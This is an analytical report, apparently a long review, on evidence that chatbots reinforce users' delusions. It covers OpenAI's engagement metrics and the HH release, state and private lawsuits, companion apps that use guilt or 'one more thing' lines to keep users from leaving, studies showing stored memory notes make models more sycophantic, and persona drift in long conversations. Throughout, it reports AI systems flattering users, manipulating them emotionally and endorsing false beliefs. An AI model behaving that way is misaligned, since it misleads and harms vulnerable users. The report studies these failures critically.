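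Some of the gains may have been harmless, since people leave when replies are bad or slow. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. But Irvine and colleagues didn't measure harm. They assumed that people who chat longer and come back are enjoying themselves, and didn't check what the selected replies said about users' beliefs. The published paper still contains drafting notes and lacks a few figures, so its finer comparisons may be less reliable.

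Chai's app is for entertainment, and its methods don't show how larger companies train their models. Meta came close to training on engagement when it trained a chatbot to earn hearts, which it chose partly because they were linked to continued use. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o describe a reward based on approval clicks, and neither they nor the Times investigation describes one based on conversation length or return visits. The claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT directly on engagement is therefore an inference from how the chatbot behaves. The investigation doesn't cover how Anthropic and Google train Claude and Gemini, so it doesn't support the same claim about them.

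### Choosing between versions

The case that metrics influence releases is stronger. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, so most of their evidence is testimony. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. This was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

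For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The reporters give no figure for the difference. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway. The main thing the investigation adds to OpenAI's own account of the decision is the information about how often users returned.

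This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers looked at return rates when they chose HH, but weaker evidence that return rates decided the choice. Users also preferred HH, and OpenAI might have released it for that reason alone. It is also uncertain whether flattery brought people back, because the update included changes to memory and fresher data, which could have made ChatGPT more useful.

Deluded users can hardly have affected the result. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. If half of such people normally return each day and a new version brought back all of them, the overall return rate would rise by only 0.035 percentage points. Even if they were ten times as common, it would rise by about a third of a point. HH probably stood out because of its effect on ordinary users. The metric could therefore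 do damage without rewarding delusions specifically, by rewarding a general habit, such as flattery, that is merely annoying to most people but dangerous to a few.

Allan Brooks started his conversation after the rollback of HH, so the version that replaced it, GG, is more relevant to his case. OpenAI had first released GG in late March. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times reporters, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have sacrificed improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If so, OpenAI kept the version Brooks used because of the model's abilities. The reporters say that a series of updates in early 2025 increased the use of ChatGPT, but they don't say whether OpenAI based the March release on return rates.

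### Growth and caution

The clearest evidence of pressure to grow dates from October 2025. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley had declared a "Code Orange", writing that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to an internal memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The public knows the memo only through the employees' descriptions.

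OpenAI still set growth targets for ChatGPT after learning that some users had been harmed. These targets can't help explain what happened to Brooks, who had already stopped his conversation in May. The targets also don't show how staff tried to meet them. GPT-5.2, a later model, had better mental health scores, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the targets had led the company to abandon this part of its safety work.

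Other testimony is about warnings OpenAI received earlier. In 2020, its policy researcher Gretchen Krueger was alarmed that vulnerable people were confiding in Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. She tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave detailed, disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI released HH the next month. Its investigators were still searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

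OpenAI therefore had reasons to worry before April, but the testimony doesn't show whether it missed the warning because it was distracted or because nobody connected the emails with the next update. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had a test for sycophancy in 2022, so competition alone doesn't explain why OpenAI still lacked one in its release process three years later.

### What the plaintiffs allege

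Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it and draws them deeper into delusions, because longer use brings in training data, subscriptions and a higher market value. The state's lawyers call sycophancy a feature designed to manipulate users into deeper conversations. That claim goes well beyond the Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI's staff recognized HH's sycophancy as a problem and that the company withdrew HH within days.

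The state's lawyers claim personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. They make every other allegation on "information and belief", a standard legal phrase for things that a party believes but doesn't know directly. The support they offer varies a good deal:

| Florida's allegation | Support in the complaint | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT affirms users to deepen conversations | A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 chats, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no" | Measurement of replies, but not of motive |
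| ChatGPT suggests new topics so that OpenAI can gain data and sell subscriptions | None for the motive | Allegation |
| ChatGPT told Brooks that he needed a paid plan | An article in Toronto Life | Press report |
| OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety testing instead of months | Employees' remarks to the press | Testimony outside court |
| OpenAI put product and revenue ahead of safety | An email to its board from Jan Leike, a former safety leader, as quoted in The New Yorker | Document, at second hand |

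Leike's email is one of the few internal documents in the complaint. Another is the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In a 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. These documents may persuade a jury that OpenAI's leaders cared about money, but neither mentions return rates or conversation length, and both predate the April 2025 update.

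The allegation about rushed testing concerns GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, which Florida says OpenAI moved to the day before a Google release. Employees described a "squeezed" process, but they were discussing the team that evaluates catastrophic risks. OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy even a year later, so several more months of the same testing would probably not have caught it.

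On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states share the same counsel and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the eight suits shouldn't count as eight independent investigations. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT's agreeable, engaging design encourages trust and can lead it to reinforce dangerous beliefs. None of these allegations has been established in court.

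Arizona's attorney general makes the most specific claim about engagement. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), she says that OpenAI "engineered ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors", partly by training it to agree with users. Experiments on sycophancy support the claim that this tendency exists, but proving that OpenAI created it to make people use ChatGPT compulsively would require records of what its engineers and managers intended. The states may get these records through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents.

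Private plaintiffs make similar claims about OpenAI's motives. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer in a group of November 2025 suits that includes Brooks's, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had blurred the line between tool and companion to increase engagement and market share. Brooks alleges that ChatGPT was a useful resource for more than two years and then changed without warning. His account is consistent with a change in the model, but it doesn't show why OpenAI would have made one.

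Michele Lantieri sued in March 2026. Her lawyers, Stranch, Jennings & Garvey (2026), say she had a psychotic break after using GPT-4o for five weeks. They allege that OpenAI ignored warnings from its own safety teams so that it could keep ChatGPT as addictive as possible. Their press release quotes ChatGPT telling Lantieri that it loved her, but it doesn't quote any warning from a safety team.

Another plaintiff, Rita Chesterton, says she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, but it kept going back to them, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*. Her allegation would be easier to check, because her chat history should show whether this happened. If it did, the habit persisted despite her requests, though a model could also learn such a habit from example replies that end with an offer of help.

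### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI gave its fullest answer on engagement in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on August 4, before any of these suits. It said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get done what they came to do, and that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful, and that it hopes satisfied users will subscribe for the long term. In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion.

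This document is consistent with the testimony about HH, since Turley, the four employees and the company all say OpenAI tracks return visits. It doesn't show how much weight managers give those visits when they choose a version. Time and return visits do differ as measures, as Chai's results show, but the distinction is less reassuring than it sounds. Brooks came back day after day for three weeks, and by OpenAI's reasoning each visit was a sign that ChatGPT was useful to him.

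OpenAI has replied publicly to the lawsuits by discussing its safeguards. Fortune reported that the company called the situations in the November 2025 suits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. After Florida sued, OpenAI listed protections for minors, such as age prediction and tools for parents, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that the company gave a similar response to the eight states' suit and said it would keep improving those protections. OpenAI made these statements to the press, and its legal defence may rest on other arguments.

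### Goodbyes on companion apps

People also stay in conversations that they aren't enjoying. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the responses used emotional pressure to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint that the companion had something more to tell. The rates were 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never did this.

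De Freitas and colleagues say the contrast with Flourish supports the idea that an app's purpose influences its behaviour. That is plausible, but Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways. Chai also had the lowest rate of the five, even though its engineers had published their method for maximizing engagement two years earlier. On several apps, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been clingy because their creators wrote them that way. The paper leaves open whether the behaviour comes from optimization, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning.

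The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. They had 1,161 people talk to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person was randomly assigned a polite farewell or one of five manipulative ones. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other tactics also worked, though less well. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Because the farewells were randomly assigned, the difference can be attributed to them, whereas the link between romantic messages and longer chats is ambiguous.

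In a second experiment, the "one more thing" line worked just as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. In a third, people imagined getting each farewell from an app. When the companion grabbed the user's arm, people's intention to quit the app rose from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale, but the "one more thing" line didn't raise it. A company that measured both session length and retention would have reason to drop the crude tactics and keep this subtle one, which resembles the cliffhangers that Jared Moore noticed in Brooks's transcript.

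This is good evidence that some chatbots try to prolong conversations and that people respond. But De Freitas and colleagues chose to study companion apps rather than general assistants such as ChatGPT, and they measured a few extra minutes of chat, not return visits over several weeks. They also didn't measure delusions, and a chatbot can try to prolong a conversation without endorsing a user's false beliefs, or endorse them without trying to prolong it.

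### Return visits and delusions

The engagement claim still needs evidence that optimizing for return visits makes a chatbot reinforce delusions more when everything else stays the same. By Shapira's theorem, it would if endorsing a user's delusion earns more of this reward than the other replies the model could give. This is plausible, since people probably prefer to return to a chatbot that agrees with them, but a delusion can also end in a crisis or a painful discovery that drives the user away. And because nearly all the training data would come from people without delusions, much depends on whether a reward model that has learned to score flattery highly in ordinary conversations also does so in delusional ones.

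As in Shapira's model, the size of the effect would also depend on how often the chatbot already endorses the delusion. If the chatbot generates four replies and the one shown is chosen by a reward model that always scores endorsements highest, the endorsement rate rises from 1% to about 4%, or from 30% to 76%.

Researchers could use Chai's method to test whether rewarding engagement makes a chatbot endorse delusions more often. They could give one chatbot a set of delusional conversations, have it write four replies to each, and compare replies picked at random with those picked by a reward model trained on return visits. The same chatbot would write all the replies, so any difference would come from the engagement reward. If both sets endorsed delusions equally often, rewarding engagement could still do harm by keeping deluded people in conversation for longer, but it would not explain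 why the chatbot agrees with them.

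## Tests of memory carried between conversations

Critics say that persistent memory can carry a delusion into a new conversation, where the model accepts it from the start. Several research groups have tested whether stored notes about a user make models more sycophantic, and mostly they do. But these tests use ordinary mistakes and everyday advice. Nobody appears to have published a test that compares how a commercial chatbot responds to delusional users with its memory on and off.

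### How a false belief reaches the next conversation

A memory system typically works in three steps. A language model reads a conversation and writes short notes about the user (extraction). When the user starts another conversation, the system picks out the notes that seem relevant (retrieval). It then adds them to the new context, so the model reads them along with the user's question.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to add a fixed set of notes about the user at the start of each conversation, without searching for relevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases this conclusion on system prompts that people have extracted. A note about a delusion would then be in the context even when the user only wanted a recipe.

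*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of mistaken beliefs passing through these steps. In one, a simulated user claims that vegetarians and meat-eaters smoke about equally, so researchers comparing their health can ignore smoking. The chatbot replies that smoking often differs between the groups and that researchers should account for it, but the user keeps the same view. Mem0, a commercial memory system, then records in a single note that the user has analysed dietary studies and believes smoking habits are similar across the groups. The note omits the chatbot's objection.

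Mem0 returns every note it has, so retrieval is trivial here. In a new conversation, the model gets the note and a multiple-choice question about which lifestyle factors do *not* distort such comparisons. It answered correctly without the note, but with the note it switches to the answer that fits the user's claim. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy and distinguishes it from ordinary sycophancy, in which the user states an opinion in the current message. An opinion stored in memory can influence the answer even if the new question doesn't mention it.

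ChatGPT had memory well before its main competitors. OpenAI began testing saved memories in February 2024, more than a year before it added the chat-history feature. For Gemini, Pulipaka and colleagues cite a Google release note from November 19, 2024, when Google gave paying subscribers priority for memory. For Claude, they cite Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of memory for teams at work.

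### Notes compared with the full conversation

Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark called MIST from 598 existing questions about science, medicine and everyday moral choices. For each question, a language model generated a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then generated a short conversation in which a user defended the misconception and a chatbot politely corrected it. The researchers put the original question to five models, along with either the full conversation or notes made from it by one of three memory systems. They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model had answered correctly without the earlier conversation but now chose the answer that the misconception favoured.

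On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 gave sycophantic answers 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With notes, the rate was 41.2% for Mem0, 34.3% for MemOS and 18.1% for Zep. On science and medicine, it rose from 1.1% to 3.5% with Mem0, and the other two systems had similar effects. Other models followed the same pattern. With Mem0's notes on moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2% and Kimi K2.5 from 16.2% to 69.8%. Of the 30 combinations of model, memory system and subject, sycophancy was higher with notes than with the full conversation in 29. (The exception, MiniMax 2.5 with MemOS on science, was within the margin of error.)

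The moral results are the most striking but the least relevant to delusions. In one question, a bully demands lunch money from a boy called Sam. The "correct" answer is that Sam should stand up to the bully. The "sycophantic" answer is that he should run out of the room, which matches the user's earlier remark that it's safer to walk away, but many sensible people would also choose to run. A chatbot might also reasonably consider a person's values when giving moral advice, so some of the answers the benchmark counts as errors may be personalization.

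Scientific misconceptions are closer to delusions because they are false claims about the world. Notes tripled GPT-5.2's rate of sycophancy on these, but the increase was under three percentage points. On mathematics questions, which the model nearly always got right, the researchers found practically no sycophancy with or without memory. They think sycophancy is most pronounced when a question is ambiguous and the model is less sure of the answer. Shapira's theorem similarly implies that training barely increases agreement with a claim that the base model almost always rejects. These results offer some reassurance about delusions that contradict a textbook, but less about ideas like Allan Brooks's chronoarithmics, which was too vague to check against known answers.

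How much harm memory does also depends on what the user would have done without it. For someone who would have continued the same chat, memory should be compared with the full conversation. But someone who opens a new chat for a second opinion would otherwise get a model with no history. Compared with no history, Mem0 raised GPT-5.2's sycophancy from 1.0% to 41.2% on moral questions and from 1.3% to 3.5% on science questions.

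### What the notes leave out

Bensal and colleagues blame extraction, because a memory system that takes notes mainly on what the user says will record the misconception and lose the correction. To test this, they changed who said what in the first conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 then gave sycophantic answers to the moral questions.

| First conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
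|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot agrees with the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Chatbot firmly corrects the user, who persists | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot firmly corrects the user, who retracts | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

Mem0 performed almost the same whether the chatbot had agreed with the user or firmly corrected them. Zep, which also stores notes on what the chatbot said, did better when the chatbot had objected. All three systems picked up a retraction by the user, which cut sycophancy with Mem0 from 42.1% to 6.9%.

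The researchers also tried two fixes for Mem0. When they relabelled the chatbot's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would record both sides, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 20.3%. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of the whole exchange lowered it to 12.8%. The summaries were about as short as ordinary notes, so brevity alone doesn't explain the problem. Neither change made the model worse at recalling facts from long conversations. This is good evidence that missing corrections cause a large part of the effect.

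Lost corrections can't cause all of the increase in sycophancy, though. When the chatbot had agreed with the user, there was no correction to lose, yet Mem0's notes still raised sycophancy from 15.5% to 43.7%. In the smoking example, Zep's notes kept the chatbot's objection that smoking habits can vary significantly between dietary groups, but the model still switched to the wrong answer.

Part of the remaining effect seems to come from presenting text as a memory. In another experiment, 12.6% of the model's moral answers were sycophantic when the researchers gave it the complete conversation with minimal instructions, and 21.4% were when they presented the same conversation as memories. The experiment doesn't show why the presentation matters, but a model may treat a list of memories as established background about the user and an old argument as still open to dispute.

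The row in which the chatbot agrees best matches a delusional spiral, in which the chatbot has usually been agreeing all along. In that row, Mem0 produces nearly three times as much sycophancy as the full conversation, compared with about seven times in the headline result. On science questions, the rate was 2.8% with the full conversation and 4.1% to 8.5% with notes. The headline figure therefore probably overstates how much memory adds once a chatbot is already endorsing a delusion.

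Notes make the model more likely to follow the user, which can also help when the user is right. On science questions where the simulated user had been right and the model wrong, notes led the model to correct its answer 38–43% of the time, about as often as the full conversation did.

### Memory profiles from real use

MIST uses language models to simulate users. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead studied 38 students recruited from American colleges, who used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would. Each student sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then used another prompt to condense each student's conversation into a memory profile.

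The researchers chose ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that all ten posters had behaved badly. The researchers rewrote the posts as questions any student might ask, ending with some version of "Was I wrong?", and put them to five models. GPT-4o labelled a reply sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Its labels matched the majority of three human judges for 81.5% of a sample of replies.

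| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with the two-week conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

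The paper reports these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points. A 45-point increase would take Gemini from excusing the person in three out of ten replies to about three out of four. For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, as in MIST.

However, the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and the full conversation didn't. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have mattered more than anything in the profile. Two other results also suggest that the profile's contents may not have been the main cause. How well a model understood a student's personality had no significant effect on how often it excused them. Adding unrelated, machine-written conversations, which contained nothing about the student, made three of the models 5 to 15 points more sycophantic. A fairer test would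 have given the same instruction with an empty profile.

The distinction may not matter much to users, since a commercial memory feature could come with similar instructions, but it matters for deciding what to fix. If the instruction causes most of the increase in sycophancy, a company could rewrite it without deleting anyone's notes. The GPT 5.1 result also shows that a profile and an instruction to use it don't always make a model more sycophantic. All of this evidence concerns judgments about whether a student behaved badly. A model that too readily excuses a user's behaviour in a quarrel may still dispute a user's claim that the neighbours are spying on them.

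### Tests built to provoke failure

In the part of PersistBench about sycophancy, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models notes that included a belief or trait of the user, then asked a neutral question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97% of the items. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 59%, and GPT-4o failed on 88%.

That number doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, kept the most effective ones, and checked that these also worked on models they hadn't used in the search. They also gave each model three attempts at every item and counted the item as failed if any reply was sycophantic. A model whose replies each had an independent 70% chance of being sycophantic would fail about 97% of items. PersistBench is more useful for comparing models or testing a remedy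 than for estimating risk.

To reduce sycophancy, the researchers tried giving the model only notes that closely resembled the question. With a strict threshold, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter came close to switching memory off. Having another model select the notes left sycophancy nearly unchanged. Selecting notes by relevance probably wouldn't protect a user who asks about their delusion, because the notes about it are relevant.

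Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that adding memory lowered models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1% on a test of excessive personalization. This range does not measure sycophancy alone, because the test also penalizes repetitive answers and irrelevant personal remarks, which a model can hardly make without notes about the user.

The sycophancy scores are more informative. One set of questions contained factual errors related to the user's interests and invited the model to agree. On a scale where 100 means that the model always resisted, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. These effects are much larger than those in MIST on factual questions. The tests used different models and scoring methods, but they also differ in that MIST puts the user's claim only in the notes, whereas here the user also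 makes or implies a false claim in the current message. Someone with a delusion would probably do the same, so MIST's small increase on science questions may understate the danger.

### When the agent writes its own notes

In most of these experiments, the researchers or a separate program supplied the notes. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and select what to save in their notes. They tested 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim during a five-message chat. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept any notes the agent had saved, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

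The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. The second figure isn't zero because an answer can side with a claim by coincidence. The agent chose what to save, so this comparison isn't a proper experiment. An agent that found a claim convincing would be more likely both to save it and to agree with it later. But among runs of the same task by the same model in the same program, the gap was still 25.3 points, so differences between tasks and models explain only a small part of the overall gap.

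The notes also changed what the user had said. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact about the user. In 25%, it dropped any sign that the claim came from the user. This is the most worrying finding for delusions, because a note that reads "the user's mathematical discovery" gives a later model no indication that the user only thought he may have found a new kind of mathematics. Mao and colleagues found that later answers treated a claim as fact most often when the note had already given it more authority than the user had.

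Retracting a claim was less effective here than in MIST. When the user retracted it in a conversation after the agent had saved it, failures in one of the programs fell only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered them to 30.3%. The timing probably explains the difference. MIST's users changed their minds before the system wrote its notes, so the notes could record the retraction. If a person recovers from a delusion weeks later and tells the chatbot so, the old notes may remain.

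Newer models did much better overall, agreeing with users' claims less often and saving them less often. In Hermes-Agent, GPT-6 Sol relied on the user's claim in about 15% of runs, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. But across the newest generation of four model families, the failure rate was still 2.4 times as high when the agent had saved the claim as when it had not, up from 1.6 times in the previous generation.

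### From ordinary mistakes to delusions

Together, these studies are good evidence that memory can increase sycophancy. Although they used different notes, questions and scoring methods, most models became more agreeable with notes than without. ChatGPT may be an exception, since OpenAI has reported no evidence of a broad increase in its sycophancy.

The evidence that memory makes a chatbot reinforce delusions is much weaker, because none of the tests involved a delusional user. They used claims a reasonable person might believe, such as those about smoking rates or clutter, and memory seems to influence models less when they are confident of the answer. A stored note that the user receives messages through the television might even help the model detect an illness that a single question wouldn't reveal. But if the chatbot had spent a week endorsing those messages, the system might record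 them as a spiritual gift. Memory could therefore make a chatbot more or less likely to reinforce delusions, depending on what the system writes down.

Most of the memory systems were also third-party products or simple substitutes that the researchers built. Jain and colleagues couldn't test the memory features of commercial chatbots, because companies don't offer them through the API. Pulipaka and colleagues came closest by inserting notes into a system prompt modelled on real ones, but they wrote the notes themselves. Their test therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have recorded a delusion, or how it would have worded the note.

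Moore and colleagues list six earlier tests of how chatbots respond to delusions, all with simulated conversations, and they describe none that compares memory on with memory off. Kirgis and colleagues kept memory out of their conversations on the ChatGPT website, but their method would suit such a comparison. A tester could hold the same delusional conversation on two accounts, one with memory on and one with it off, then start a new conversation on each the next day and ask for a fresh opinion. This would take many pairs of accounts, because replies vary even between identical accounts. It would also take a lot of copying and pasting, which may be why nobody has done it.

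### Whether spirals began before memory

Another way to test the claim is to check whether people fell into delusional spirals before chatbots had memory. If they did, memory isn't necessary for these spirals.

According to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard introduced the idea of AI psychosis in 2023, before any of the three main chatbots had memory. But he was describing something chatbots might do, so his warning isn't evidence that delusional spirals were already happening.

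The cases that made the news date mostly from 2025, when ChatGPT had been saving notes for at least several months. They can tell us little about saved notes, but they do say something about the chat-history feature. The emails about mysteries of the universe reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, which by OpenAI's dates was before subscribers got that feature. If those dates are right, the feature can't have caused these early experiences, though it may have made later ones worse. (The Times reporters' date of February would leave it a possible cause.)

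Without memory of earlier conversations, Claude Opus 4 reinforced delusions when given an excerpt of Brooks's chat, and GPT-4o did so in temporary chats. But showing that a person can spiral without such memory would take a real case in which the product had no memory or the user had turned it off.

Brooks's transcript shows ChatGPT already reassuring him about his sanity on the first day, when it can't have had notes about his theory because the theory didn't exist the day before. Memory could have mattered later, by carrying the theory into any new chat he opened. Gemini gave him a second opinion with no record of what ChatGPT had told him, and a new ChatGPT conversation with memory on might not have given him the same one.

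## Tests that lengthen the conversation

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. The company said parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. OpenAI gave no figures and didn't say how long a conversation has to be before this happens.

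That example concerns suicide, but OpenAI also described a failure closer to delusions. A user who hasn't slept for two nights might say they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might miss the danger, or take the message as play and reinforce the idea by exploring it. This could happen in the first reply, so conversation length can't fully explain why chatbots reinforce delusions.

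OpenAI has since reported progress. In October 2025, it said its updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The May update didn't cover delusions, for which the best evidence on conversation length comes from outside researchers.

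### What could change as a conversation grows

A model's safety training can't wear away during a conversation, so something in the growing context must outweigh it. Through in-context learning, the model may copy whatever patterns fill the conversation. It may also stay consistent with its earlier replies, and so keep endorsing a theory it has already endorsed. Or it may drift out of the assistant role it learned in training and play another character, such as a prophet or a devoted partner.

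These explanations predict different results. If consistency is the main cause, replacing the chatbot's earlier endorsements with corrections should remove most of the effect. If the model copies whatever is in its context, both the user's messages and the chatbot's should contribute to the effect. If the model drifts out of character, the effect should appear much sooner with some subjects than with others.

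Early research on drift studied characters that models were told to play. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. Li and colleagues suspected that attention decay was the cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains that as the conversation grows, the system prompt becomes a smaller part of the text and the model gives it less weight.

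Attention decay could weaken any safeguard that a company writes into the system prompt. It explains the loss of trained behaviour less well, because training isn't part of the context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also cites evidence that models return to their default behaviour when they stop following a user's instructions. For a model with good safety training, that default should be safe.

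A model can also drift from its default role as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* examined when this happens by having three open models talk with simulated users for up to 15 turns, in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant role when they helped with coding or writing, but moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All four subjects had the same limit on length, so length alone can't explain the difference.

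The drift also didn't look like gradual wear. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the model in its usual role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience pulled it away. A long delusional conversation may therefore be dangerous largely because the user keeps sending messages of the second sort. (What the user writes also depends on what the model said before, so the history still matters indirectly.)

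The researchers then kept the model's internal activity within its normal range, a technique they call activation capping. They repeated the conversation in which Qwen had told a worried user that they weren't losing touch with reality. Given the same user messages, the capped model hedged and did not reinforce the delusion. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the internal activity directly. But it is one conversation, and the capped model also replied differently earlier on, so it had fewer endorsements to stay consistent with. The three models are also smaller and less capable than those in the most popular chatbots.

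### Changes of mind without a delusion

Models also change their answers during conversations unrelated to mental illness. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. After a debate with another model, GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7% of the moral and safety questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 on 24.9%. When the other model used factual arguments to persuade it, GPT-5 switched sides on 72.7%.

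GPT-5 switched its answer on only 1.7% of political questions after researching political figures online. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and the research left only short excerpts in the context. Still, it suggests that extra text has little effect unless it pushes the model toward a particular answer.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. The models' stated opinions changed early and then levelled off, while their actions, such as which tool they chose for a task, kept changing. If delusional conversations follow the same pattern, a chatbot might agree with a user's theory almost at once but become willing to help the user act on it only later. Allan Brooks's conversation went in that order, but that may be because he had no discovery to report on the first day.

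In another test, Geng and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a text change a model's answers. They had Grok 4 read conservative books with the 200 sentences most closely related to each political question blacked out. Grok 4 still switched its answer in 90% of cases, the same rate as with the complete text. The researchers conclude that the general framing matters more than specific facts. However, Grok 4 also switched in 90% of cases when it read only those 200 sentences. Either part of the text was enough alone, so the test doesn't show which one was responsible when the model read both. The researchers acknowledge that the mechanism remains unclear.

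### One delusional conversation at three lengths

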